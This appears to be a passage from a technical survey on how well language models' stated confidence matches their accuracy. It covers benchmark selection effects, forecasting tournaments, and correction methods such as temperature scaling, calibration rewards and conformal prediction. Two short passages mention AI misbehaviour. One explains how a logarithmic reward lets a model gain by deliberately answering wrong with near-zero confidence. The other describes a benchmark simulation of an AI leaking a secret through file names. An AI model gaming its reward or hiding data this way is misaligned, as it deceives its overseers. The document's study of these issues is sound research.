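Calibration error has fallen since the launch in January 2025, but this can happen when a model gets more answers right without becoming less confident. Google's models fit this pattern. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, accuracy rose by 42 points and calibration error fell by 37, so average confidence may not have fallen. GPT-5, however, was less confident on average than GPT-4o. Its average confidence was at most 75%, below the lowest possible value for GPT-4o.

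Models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in calibration. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard of 7 August 2025, six models with accuracies between 17.8% and 21.6% had calibration errors from 34 to 72. For the model with an error of 34, stated confidence averaged at most 54%.

The newest figures come from a later version of Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, whose latest dated note is from 17 September 2026. The top entry has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The next two have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20, the lowest on the list, and 51. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, a recent addition, has an accuracy of 46.1% and no calibration error listed.

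The organisers interpreted the high calibration errors at launch as a sign of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model could invent every answer and have a calibration error of 0 if it stated 0% confidence each time. A model that was always right but stated 0% would have an error of 100. The exam's calibration error therefore measures how closely a model's stated probabilities match its accuracy, not how often it makes things up.

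### Questions chosen because models failed them

Before human review, the organisers tested each question on four leading models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. They also tested questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed this check.

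As with MSQA, this procedure makes the screening models look overconfident even if they are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 submitted questions, half with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.3. It gets 450 + 150 = 600 right, and the organisers discard those. The 400 left over are 50 questions at 0.9 and 350 at 0.3. If the model gives the same answers again, its accuracy is 0 and its average confidence is

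(50 × 0.9 + 350 × 0.3) / 400 = 0.375

The model's calibration error is 42 on the exam's scale, although it was 0 on the full set of submissions. This increase is smaller if the model's answers vary between runs, because it may get a question right after failing it once. The organisers say this variation is why the screening models got any questions right.

However, selection can only explain so much. A calibrated model is right most often where it is most confident, so the filter mainly removes its high-confidence answers. If c is the model's confidence in each answer and E denotes the average over all submissions, its average confidence in its wrong answers is

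E[c(1 − c)] / E[1 − c] ≤ E[c]

A calibrated model's average confidence across all submissions equals its accuracy on them. It can therefore average 82% confidence on its wrong answers only if it answered at least 82% of all submissions correctly. About 19% of attempts passed the check, so the screening models together solved roughly 80%, and any single model presumably solved fewer. If GPT-4o was overconfident throughout the exam, its average confidence there was at least 82%. Selection probably explains a good part of its calibration error, but GPT-4o must also have been overconfident on the full set of submissions.

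Models that took no part in the screening also had large calibration errors. DeepSeek R1 had an error of 73, compared with 83 to 89 for the four screening models in the table. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got nearly half the questions right in 2026 but still had an error of 51.

Later models may make the same mistakes as the earlier models used to filter the questions, because they are trained on similar text. A later model could therefore be calibrated on everything the experts submitted and still be overconfident on the questions that misled earlier models. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because developers have had access to the questions since the launch. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) compares optimising models for leaderboards to cramming for an exam. Optimising for these questions would raise accuracy and so make overconfidence look smaller.

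Errors in the reference answers can also raise calibration error. The organisers estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. If every disagreement meant a correct answer was marked wrong, and the disagreements were spread evenly across confidence levels, they would add at most about 15 points to a model's calibration error, leaving about 36 of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 51 points unexplained. The error rate may be higher in some subjects. According to an earlier version of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The organisers' own review of biology, chemistry and health questions found 18%.

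A cleaner test would use questions that the same experts wrote without seeing any model's answers. HLE-Rolling, the updated version of the exam, instead replaced some easy questions with harder ones in its September 2026 release, according to Scale Labs, so results on it may again exaggerate overconfidence.

### Hard, unfamiliar or both

The exam's rules make unfamiliar material more likely. Contributors could use unpublished research or very specific topics, such as historical details and local customs, and the organisers removed questions that a model could easily answer with a web search. One sample question is about the number of paired tendons supported by a small bone near a hummingbird's tail, a detail few texts are likely to mention.

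Other questions are hard but not obscure. One is to identify the class of graphs on which a certain random process always settles into a uniform distribution. The question includes a full definition of the process and otherwise uses standard concepts, so the difficulty lies in the reasoning.

A single calibration error for the whole exam cannot separate difficulty in recall from difficulty in reasoning. Researchers could calculate it separately for recall and reasoning questions, and compare groups on which a model is equally accurate. A difference seems plausible, since Mei and colleagues found that more reasoning effort lowered calibration error on graduate-level science but raised it on obscure facts.

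### A task with known probabilities

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a study from May 2026, varied difficulty while keeping the subject the same. Its task, LifeEval, gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Guessing within 20 years is easy for a man who has reached 80, while guessing within one year is very hard for a 25-year-old.

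The researchers calculated the correct probability from US life tables. For a guess g and a margin of r years, it is

P = Σᵢ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for ages i from g − r to g + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone of that age dies before the next birthday. Every answer can therefore be compared with its own true probability, without grouping answers into bins.

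Across 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, average stated confidence was 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 percentage points between the two margins, while the actual probability rose by 82. If the relationship between these two results is linear, the models would be overconfident on harder questions, where the actual probability is below about 66%, and underconfident on easier ones.

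The study measured this for each model as the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the best achievable accuracy does, and a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The table shows six of the models, whose average accuracy was between 53% and 54.5%.

| | Average confidence | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
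| DeepSeek R1 | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% regardless of the margin. The study's five reasoning models, which include the first three models, had an average slope of 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the six others. Accuracy was nearly the same in both groups, so the reasoning models were better calibrated because their confidence followed the difficulty more closely.

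LifeEval's subject, life expectancy, is a common topic, and the models may even have seen the life tables in training. Difficulty can therefore produce overconfidence even when the subject is familiar.

The size of the effect seems to depend on whether the difficulty is visible, as the comparison of MSQA with the Brazilian exams also suggested. GPT-4o's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by only 5 points on LifeEval, but by at least 79 points on Humanity's Last Exam if the model was overconfident throughout. LifeEval prompts include the margin, while nothing comparable in the hummingbird question shows how hard it is. The comparison is rough because selection also inflates the figure for Humanity's Last Exam.

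The study's other question sets show a similar pattern. Across all the sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, which they answered correctly 59% of the time. All but Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident on school science and reading comprehension. The logic result is less certain because the researchers kept only the 86 of 230 questions that every model had answered in a usable form.

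### The same pattern in people

People are also too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, which *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* traces to work by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in 1977. The paper favours a statistical explanation, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so difficulty changes accuracy more than it changes confidence.

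The effect can appear even without any bias. The model in the earlier history and chemistry example was calibrated on the mixture, but underconfident in the easier subject and overconfident in the harder one. A person who can't tell which questions are hard will show the same pattern. This explanation is less convincing for LifeEval, because the prompt includes the main source of difficulty.

Other psychologists attribute overconfidence to people's motives. A similar effect in language models gives some support to the statistical explanation, although models could also have learned it from human-written text. The researchers did not test people on LifeEval, so the pattern can be compared between people and models, but not its size.

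*GRACE* (2025) is a benchmark that compares the calibration of people and models on the same clues. Each question reveals its clues one at a time, as in a quiz where contestants buzz in once they are confident enough. However, the question writers worked with models to find clues that would mislead models but be clear to people. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this could make models look worse calibrated than they would on ordinary questions.

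### Invented worlds

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark, extends the idea of known probabilities to material with rules that no model can have memorised. Its programs simulate peer review, companies' debts and an AI system that may be leaking a secret through file names. Each program generates short memos and outcomes but hides some of the information that decides the outcome. The true probability for each memo can be calculated exactly; for example, a paper described in one memo has a 0.860 chance of acceptance.

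In the main comparison, the models saw 25 memos with their outcomes and then gave probabilities for new ones. Dai and colleagues scored a stated probability q against the true probability p with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The divergence is 0 only if q equals p. A model that states 0.95 for the paper above has a divergence of 0.06. If researchers knew only that the paper had been accepted, they would score 0.95 above the correct 0.86. Ordinary benchmarks need many outcomes to detect this overconfidence, whereas ProbabilityBench can detect it from a single answer.

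Among the 16 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence on peer review, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two simulations. Eight of the 16 were decision models, such as Jev and Perplexity Decider, which are built to output probabilities directly. The decision models offered most of the best combinations of price and quality. Jev's probabilities improved with more examples in peer review and credit risk, but hardly changed on the file-name task.

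These rankings don't show whether the models were overconfident, because the divergence penalises errors in both directions. It also penalises forecasts that don't distinguish between cases, so even a perfectly calibrated constant forecast would have a positive divergence.

### Events after the training cutoff

Forecasting tests models on questions whose answers did not exist when the models were trained, and usually still did not exist when they made their forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which developers enter bots built around language models. A team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) compares the professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The table gives the bot team's average score per question, where 0 means that the two teams did equally well and a negative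 number means that the professionals did better.

| Period | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a lead of about 6 points for the professionals to a similar lead for the bots. This result compares teams, and four of the ten professionals beat every bot when ranked individually.

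In other results from 2026, AI forecasters also come close to the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results from the institute's own benchmark, which compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

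These forecasting scores combine calibration with discrimination, so they don't measure calibration alone. Two forecasters can get the same score for different reasons. Suppose 100 of 200 events happen. One forecaster gives every event a probability of 0.5, for a Brier score of 0.25 and an ECE of 0. Another gives a probability of 1 to half the events, of which 75 happen, and 0 to the other half, of which 25 happen. The second forecaster also has a Brier score of 0.25, but an ECE of 0.25.

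Scores also depend on how difficult the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so forecasters have to be compared with one another. A tie with professionals suggests that the bots' probabilities are not badly miscalibrated overall, unless better discrimination offsets poor calibration. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, judges that AI agents are close to top human level but still sometimes overconfident.

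### What search, averaging and adjustment add

A tournament bot is more than a language model, most obviously because it can look things up. Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic for one Metaculus question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The British company Mantic gives its system paywalled data, the Hindustan Times reports. Such a system may have read the latest news before making a forecast, so the circumstances of the event are much less unfamiliar to it than to the model alone, even though the result is still unknown.

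Averaging also improves scores without improving any model. If several forecasts f₁ to fₙ for the same event have the mean m, and y is the outcome, then

(m − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − variance of the fᵢ

Suppose three bots assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to an event that happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. The mean forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16. The mean forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, and the improvement is larger when the forecasts differ more.

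Adding weak bots can make a team worse. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while a team of the top ten scored −0.26. The top ten's near tie with the professionals therefore depended on choosing good bots as well as combining them.

Averaging changes calibration too, and not always for the better. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and two bots each see a different, independent clue that is right 80% of the time. Each bot correctly says 0.8 when its clue points to yes. When both clues do, the true probability is

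(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

The average is only 0.8, which is underconfident even though both bots are calibrated. If the bots were overconfident, averaging could instead improve calibration. A team's good calibration is therefore weak evidence about the calibration of its individual models.

Developers can test a system on a past event by giving it only the information available beforehand, then change its instructions if the forecast was poor. People can't repeat a forecast in this way, because they remember what happened. For a model, the test is fair only if the event took place after its training cutoff. Otherwise the result may be in its training data, which could make the model look better calibrated than it will be on future events.

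Metaculus' *FutureEval* comes closer to testing models themselves. Besides the tournaments, it runs major models with one fixed prompt on most open Metaculus questions, so differences between developers' tools don't affect the ranking. To measure how much of the calibration comes from the model, researchers could plot a reliability diagram for a model without search, then replot it for the same model and questions as they add search, averaging and adjustment one at a time.

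## Whether corrections learned in one domain hold in another

Most corrections for a model's overconfidence need graded answers, which are usually scarce in an unfamiliar domain. Developers therefore tend to fit a correction on questions that are easy to grade, such as trivia or school mathematics, and use it elsewhere. Whether this works depends on the kind of correction and on how much the new questions differ from the old ones.

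### Temperature and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling divides the logits z by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. Developers choose the T that gives the right answers the highest probability, on a log scale, across a set of graded examples. For a confidence c that comes without logits, such as a stated 90%, they can apply the same idea to the odds:

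c′ / (1 − c′) = [c / (1 − c)]^(1/T)

A confidence of 0.9 has odds of 9. A temperature of T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving 3, so the confidence becomes 0.75. This is correct for a domain where 75% of such answers are right, but still 0.35 too high for one where only 40% are.

Temperature scaling cannot change a two-way confidence of 0.5, because its odds are 1 and every root of 1 is 1. Platt scaling can, because it has a second parameter:

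ln[c′ / (1 − c′)] = a × ln[c / (1 − c)] + b

With a = 1/T and b = 0, this is temperature scaling. With a = 1, it multiplies all odds by the same factor, like the earlier correction for label shift.

Neither method changes the AUROC of a confidence score as long as a is positive, because the answers stay in the same order of confidence.

Applying a temperature to the logits of several options, by contrast, can change which of two questions has the higher confidence. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12 to the four options of one question, and 0.60 and 0.40 to the two options of another. With T = 2, the leading probabilities become 0.43 and 0.55, so the second question now has the higher confidence, although the model's chosen answers stay the same.

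Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) show in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* that rescaling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones when all have the same confidence. In their example, a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, 80% of the answers are right, and all the wrong ones confuse minutes with hours. Lowering the confidence to 0.8 improves the expected Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. Someone who checked the units could predict every error and reach a score of 0, which rescaling alone cannot do.

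### A temperature from the wrong domain

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four chat models on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and school science. It compared a temperature fitted on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses, with one fitted on questions like those in the test. The table gives ECE.

| | Accuracy | No correction | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from similar questions |
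|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 67% | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 45% | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 60% | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The temperature fitted on Alpaca made calibration worse for two models and better for the other two. This was a harder test than a change of subject, because Alpaca has no graded multiple-choice answers. The temperature was presumably fitted to the wording of free-text responses, while calibration was measured on the probabilities of answer letters.

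Jin and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model to spread its probability more evenly while still fitting its training responses. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, all four models had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.11 on the multiple-choice questions, lower than without any correction. However, Mistral's accuracy fell from 60% to 52%.

Temperature scaling can also do harm that ECE does not reveal. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. The temperatures were below 1, which made the predictions more extreme. ECE on the second collection did not consistently improve, but confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four cases.

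### Estimators trained on graded answers

A trained estimator can use information beyond the model's original confidence, so it can improve how answers are ranked as well as the confidence values themselves. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) ran an early test of whether such training carries over. For each type of addition and subtraction problem, they measured how often GPT-3 was right on 100 questions. They then fine-tuned it to state that frequency after its answers.

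They tested the result on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3 did much better on the second group than on its training problems, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21%. In the table, calibration error is ECE with equal numbers of answers in each bin. The constant is the single confidence that gave the best Brier score on the training problems.

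| | Several answers, calibration error | Several answers, Brier | Multiply and divide, calibration error | Multiply and divide, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.164 | 0.220 | 0.190 | 0.155 |
| P(True), trained | 0.384 | 0.337 | 0.071 | 0.117 |
| Answer tokens, untrained | 0.337 | 0.374 | 0.094 | 0.104 |
| Constant | 0.311 | 0.341 | 0.085 | 0.153 |

On the questions with several answers, GPT-3 was right more often than in training, so the constant was 31 points too low. The trained model's stated confidence rose on these easier questions but was still too low, with about half the constant's error. On multiplication and division, the trained model had a higher calibration error than the constant and almost the same Brier score. GPT-3's token probabilities before this training did better than the trained model there on both measures.

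Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, used much more varied training questions. They graded about 20,000 answers to questions from 16 benchmarks and fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to predict whether an answer was right. On a version of MMLU without answer options, training on 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000.

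Almost none of the training questions were from the social sciences, but the estimates worked about as well on those subjects as on others. They also transferred between multiple-choice and free-text questions, although transfer from multiple choice to free text was harder. Estimates from a small network that used the model's activations as input, without changing the model, did not transfer well in that direction.

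Kapoor and colleagues also tested what the models had learned by keeping the questions and grades in the training data but replacing the answers with wrong ones. A model trained this way could learn only which questions tend to cause errors. Its estimates were surprisingly good, but much worse than those of a model trained on the real answers. In another test, Mistral 7B predicted Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama 2 7B did.

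These estimators therefore seem to rely on the question and answer rather than on information specific to the answering model. This means one estimator can serve several models, and *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes a Qwen3 8B model trained on graded answers from eight others. But an estimator cannot easily check an answer about a fact it has never learned, such as who founded a particular village, so there is little reason to expect good estimates on such facts.

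Later studies found that probes carry over less well. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes worked reasonably well on new datasets within the same domain, especially mathematics, but not consistently in other domains. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), a probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.68 on questions like its training questions and 0.55, 0.48 and 0.31 in three less similar settings, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one. A trained estimator can therefore lose much of its discrimination in a new domain, whereas rescaling a confidence score leaves its discrimination unchanged.

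### Rewarding honest probabilities

Reinforcement learning can reward the confidence a model states instead of giving it a target to copy. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the researchers introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers and states a confidence c. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

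R = y − (c − y)²

The first term rewards accuracy and the second subtracts the Brier score. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. If an answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is

q − [(c − q)² + q(1 − q)] = q² − (c − q)²

This is highest when c = q, where it equals q². The model does best if it gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability.

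Not every strictly proper score would work here. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a model can get a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with confidence near zero. Suppose the model's best answer has a 0.5 chance of being right. With the logarithmic penalty, giving that answer with 0.5 confidence earns an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. With the Brier penalty, the best answer earns 0.25 on average and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0.

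Damani and colleagues report that RLCR substantially improved calibration both in the training domain and outside it, while accuracy stayed high. Two later studies trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR on mathematics and measured how much of the improvement carried over:

- Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.14 on eight mathematical tests and from 0.47 to 0.31 on eight others, most of them factual.
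- Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, found that ECE fell from 0.64 to 0.35 on five sets of factual questions.

In both studies, calibration improved outside mathematics, but the average error remained above 0.3. Their results differ on whether RLCR reduces accuracy. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, the RLCR model solved 54% of the mathematical problems, compared with 64% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues got 65% and 64%, respectively.

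### Why high confidence persists

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the remaining error to the confidence levels a model states before reinforcement learning starts. Three models, including Qwen3 8B, stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model produces, so it can rarely reward low ones.

They show this with a formula. If the model states the number cᵢ with probability πᵢ, and that number earns an average reward of uᵢ, training changes the logit for cᵢ in proportion to

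πᵢ × (uᵢ − ū)

where ū is the average reward over all the numbers the model states. Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, and the model says 0.95 in 99% of its attempts and 0.3 in the other 1%. The push towards 0.3 is then about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model said the two numbers equally often.

After training, the RLCR model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

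Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, a right response gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.2. They then train on equal numbers of responses for every target, so the model also learns to state low confidence.

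With this preparation, RLCR's ECE outside mathematics fell from 0.31 to 0.18. The ECEs of four other reward schemes ranged from 0.24 to 0.48 without it and from 0.17 to 0.19 with it, so the starting point seems to matter more than the exact reward. The fine-tuning alone lowered AUROC outside mathematics from 0.66 to 0.61, and adding RLCR raised it to 0.71.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

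Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train a model to state two probabilities. Before reasoning, it states the chance c₁ that it will solve the question. After answering, it states the chance c₂ that this particular answer is right. Apart from a point for following the format, the reward is

R = y + [1 − (c₁ − s)²] + [1 − (c₂ − y)²]

Here s is the share of correct answers among several attempts at the question. If half the attempts succeed, the target for c₁ is 0.5 for every attempt, while the target for c₂ is 1 for the successful ones and 0 for the rest.

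Models with 7 and 30 billion parameters were trained on about 30,000 mathematical problems. The table gives the accuracy of the CALIBER model and the ECE of the confidence stated after the answer.

| | Accuracy | ECE before training | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78% | 0.208 | 0.092 | 0.028 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38% | 0.419 | 0.149 | 0.093 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 0.276 | 0.161 | 0.082 |
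| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.720 | 0.546 | 0.296 |
| 30B, mathematics | 82% | 0.137 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58% | 0.248 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 0.298 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.887 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

Training on mathematics clearly improved calibration on graduate-level science and trivia. It also helped on the obscure facts of SimpleQA, but a large error remained. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence on SimpleQA was about 35% and 45%, while only 5% of their answers were right. Giving every answer a confidence of 5% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.05, compared with 0.16 and 0.21 for CALIBER.

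Training that lowered ECE did not always make confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On GPQA, training brought the 7B model's confidence closer to its accuracy, but its AUROC barely changed, from 0.584 to 0.585. The 30B model's AUROC on the same questions rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

The mathematics results probably overstate performance somewhat, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which version of each model to report. They did not use the other three test sets for this choice.

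Good calibration in the training domain was also a poor predictor of calibration in other domains. Swapping the targets for the two probabilities slightly lowered the 7B model's ECE on mathematics (from 0.028 to 0.024) but greatly raised it on SimpleQA (from 0.296 to 0.529).

### A separate companion

Ni and colleagues train a second, much smaller network to estimate confidence by predicting from the model's activations whether an answer is right. They leave the model's own stated confidence unchanged. Their method, CoCal, trains the small network on activations and answer grades saved during the model's ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics. For comparison, they also train an identical network on new answers from the finished model.

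The table gives averages for Qwen3 8B over five sets of mathematical problems and five of factual questions. Ni and colleagues trained each small network with two kinds of target, and the table shows the better result for each measure.

| | Mathematics, ECE | Mathematics, AUROC | Factual, ECE | Factual, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.339 | 0.723 | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.105 | 0.857 | 0.354 | 0.666 |
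| Agreement among ten samples | 0.129 | 0.904 | 0.322 | 0.739 |
| Network trained afterwards | 0.120 | 0.876 | 0.176 | 0.667 |
| CoCal | 0.096 | 0.896 | 0.104 | 0.726 |

The model's accuracy fell from 64% to 31% between the two domains. CoCal's ECE hardly changed, but its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.73. This is the reverse of the worked example at the start, where calibration got much worse and the ranking stayed the same. Ni and colleagues suggest that CoCal carries over better than the network trained afterwards because it also learned from mistakes the model made early in training.

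CoCal's average confidence did not match accuracy on every dataset. The version with the ECE of 0.104 had an average confidence of 35% on SQuAD, where the model was right 32% of the time, but only 44% on WebQuestions, where the model was right 57% of the time. The average ECE may be low partly because most of the factual datasets were hard. CoCal also needs the model's activations, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

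### Agreement between repeated answers

These methods all need graded answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) replace the grades with a check of whether the model gives the same answer twice (*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*).

The model answers each question twice, and the method records 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. A single comparison is weak evidence about a question, but the average over many questions is informative. If the second answer matches the first in 60 of 100 cases where the token probability was 0.9, the method changes 0.9 to 0.6. It does this with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Once the function is fitted, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

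In a second version of the method, a small model first learns to predict agreement from the activations, and isotonic regression then corrects its predictions. Zollo and colleagues tested both versions on nine reasoning models. When the fitting and test questions came from the same set, average ECE was 0.197 for token probabilities, 0.069 for the first version and 0.083 for the second. A correction that used real grades reached 0.051.

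They then fitted the method on one kind of question and tested it on another. Using mathematical problems in eight languages, including English, Russian, Arabic and Indonesian, they fitted it on one group, such as the Romance languages, and tested it on the rest. They did the same between two sets of mathematical problems and among three sets of science and trivia questions. The table gives ECE.

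| | New languages | New mathematics set | New question-answering set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Stated confidence | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Agreement, from token probabilities | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Agreement, from activations | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

The version based on activations did better than uncorrected confidence in all three cases, though only slightly between the two mathematics sets, where the version based on token probabilities made calibration worse. The language results are encouraging, but none of the eight languages is as poorly documented as Amharic, and the problems did not depend on local knowledge.

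The method in the last row measures agreement directly on each test question, yet its ECE on science and trivia was still 0.141, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer. Better fitting cannot remove this limit. Zollo and colleagues prove that their method becomes calibrated to agreement as the number of questions grows, but they don't prove this for correctness. Even the guarantee for agreement no longer applies when the new questions come from a different distribution.

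Agreement among a model's sampled answers can be especially misleading on hard factual questions. In experiments by Ni and colleagues, agreement among ten samples averaged 63% on the factual sets, but only 31% of the answers were right.

Dey and colleagues train a probe on graded answers from the old domain and run it on answers to 500 ungraded questions from the new one. They then fit isotonic regression using the probe's predictions in place of grades. For two 3-billion-parameter models and three kinds of shift, this lowered the average squared error by 5% to 16% compared with a correction fitted on grades from the old domain.

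The probe's individual mistakes do little harm if they cancel out among answers with the same confidence, but a consistent bias remains however many questions the researchers add. If the probe's estimates are always 0.08 too high, the corrected confidence will be too. Such a bias is plausible in an unfamiliar domain, and nobody can detect it without graded answers.

A small change in confidence can greatly affect decisions. In one of Dey and colleagues' tests, a system accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 and sent the others for review. The correction lowered the highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero.

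### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single answer with a confidence score. It guarantees that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

For multiple-choice questions, one common version works as follows. The developer takes n graded questions and gives each a score, equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. If α is the permitted error rate, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

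k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

For a new question, the set contains every option whose score is no higher than the threshold. With 99 graded questions and α = 0.1, k is 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.3.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the graded questions and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

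Conformal prediction's 90% coverage guarantee assumes that new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, and questions from a new domain are not. Suppose calibration sets the cutoff at 0.3, so each prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives the right option a probability below 0.3 on 40% of specialist questions, the sets contain the right answer only 60% of the time. The method's output does not show that coverage has fallen below 90%.

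The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. Sets that contain the right answer for 94% of common questions and 54% of rare ones still meet the 90% target if one question in ten is rare. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a proof that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every kind of question without assumptions about the distribution.

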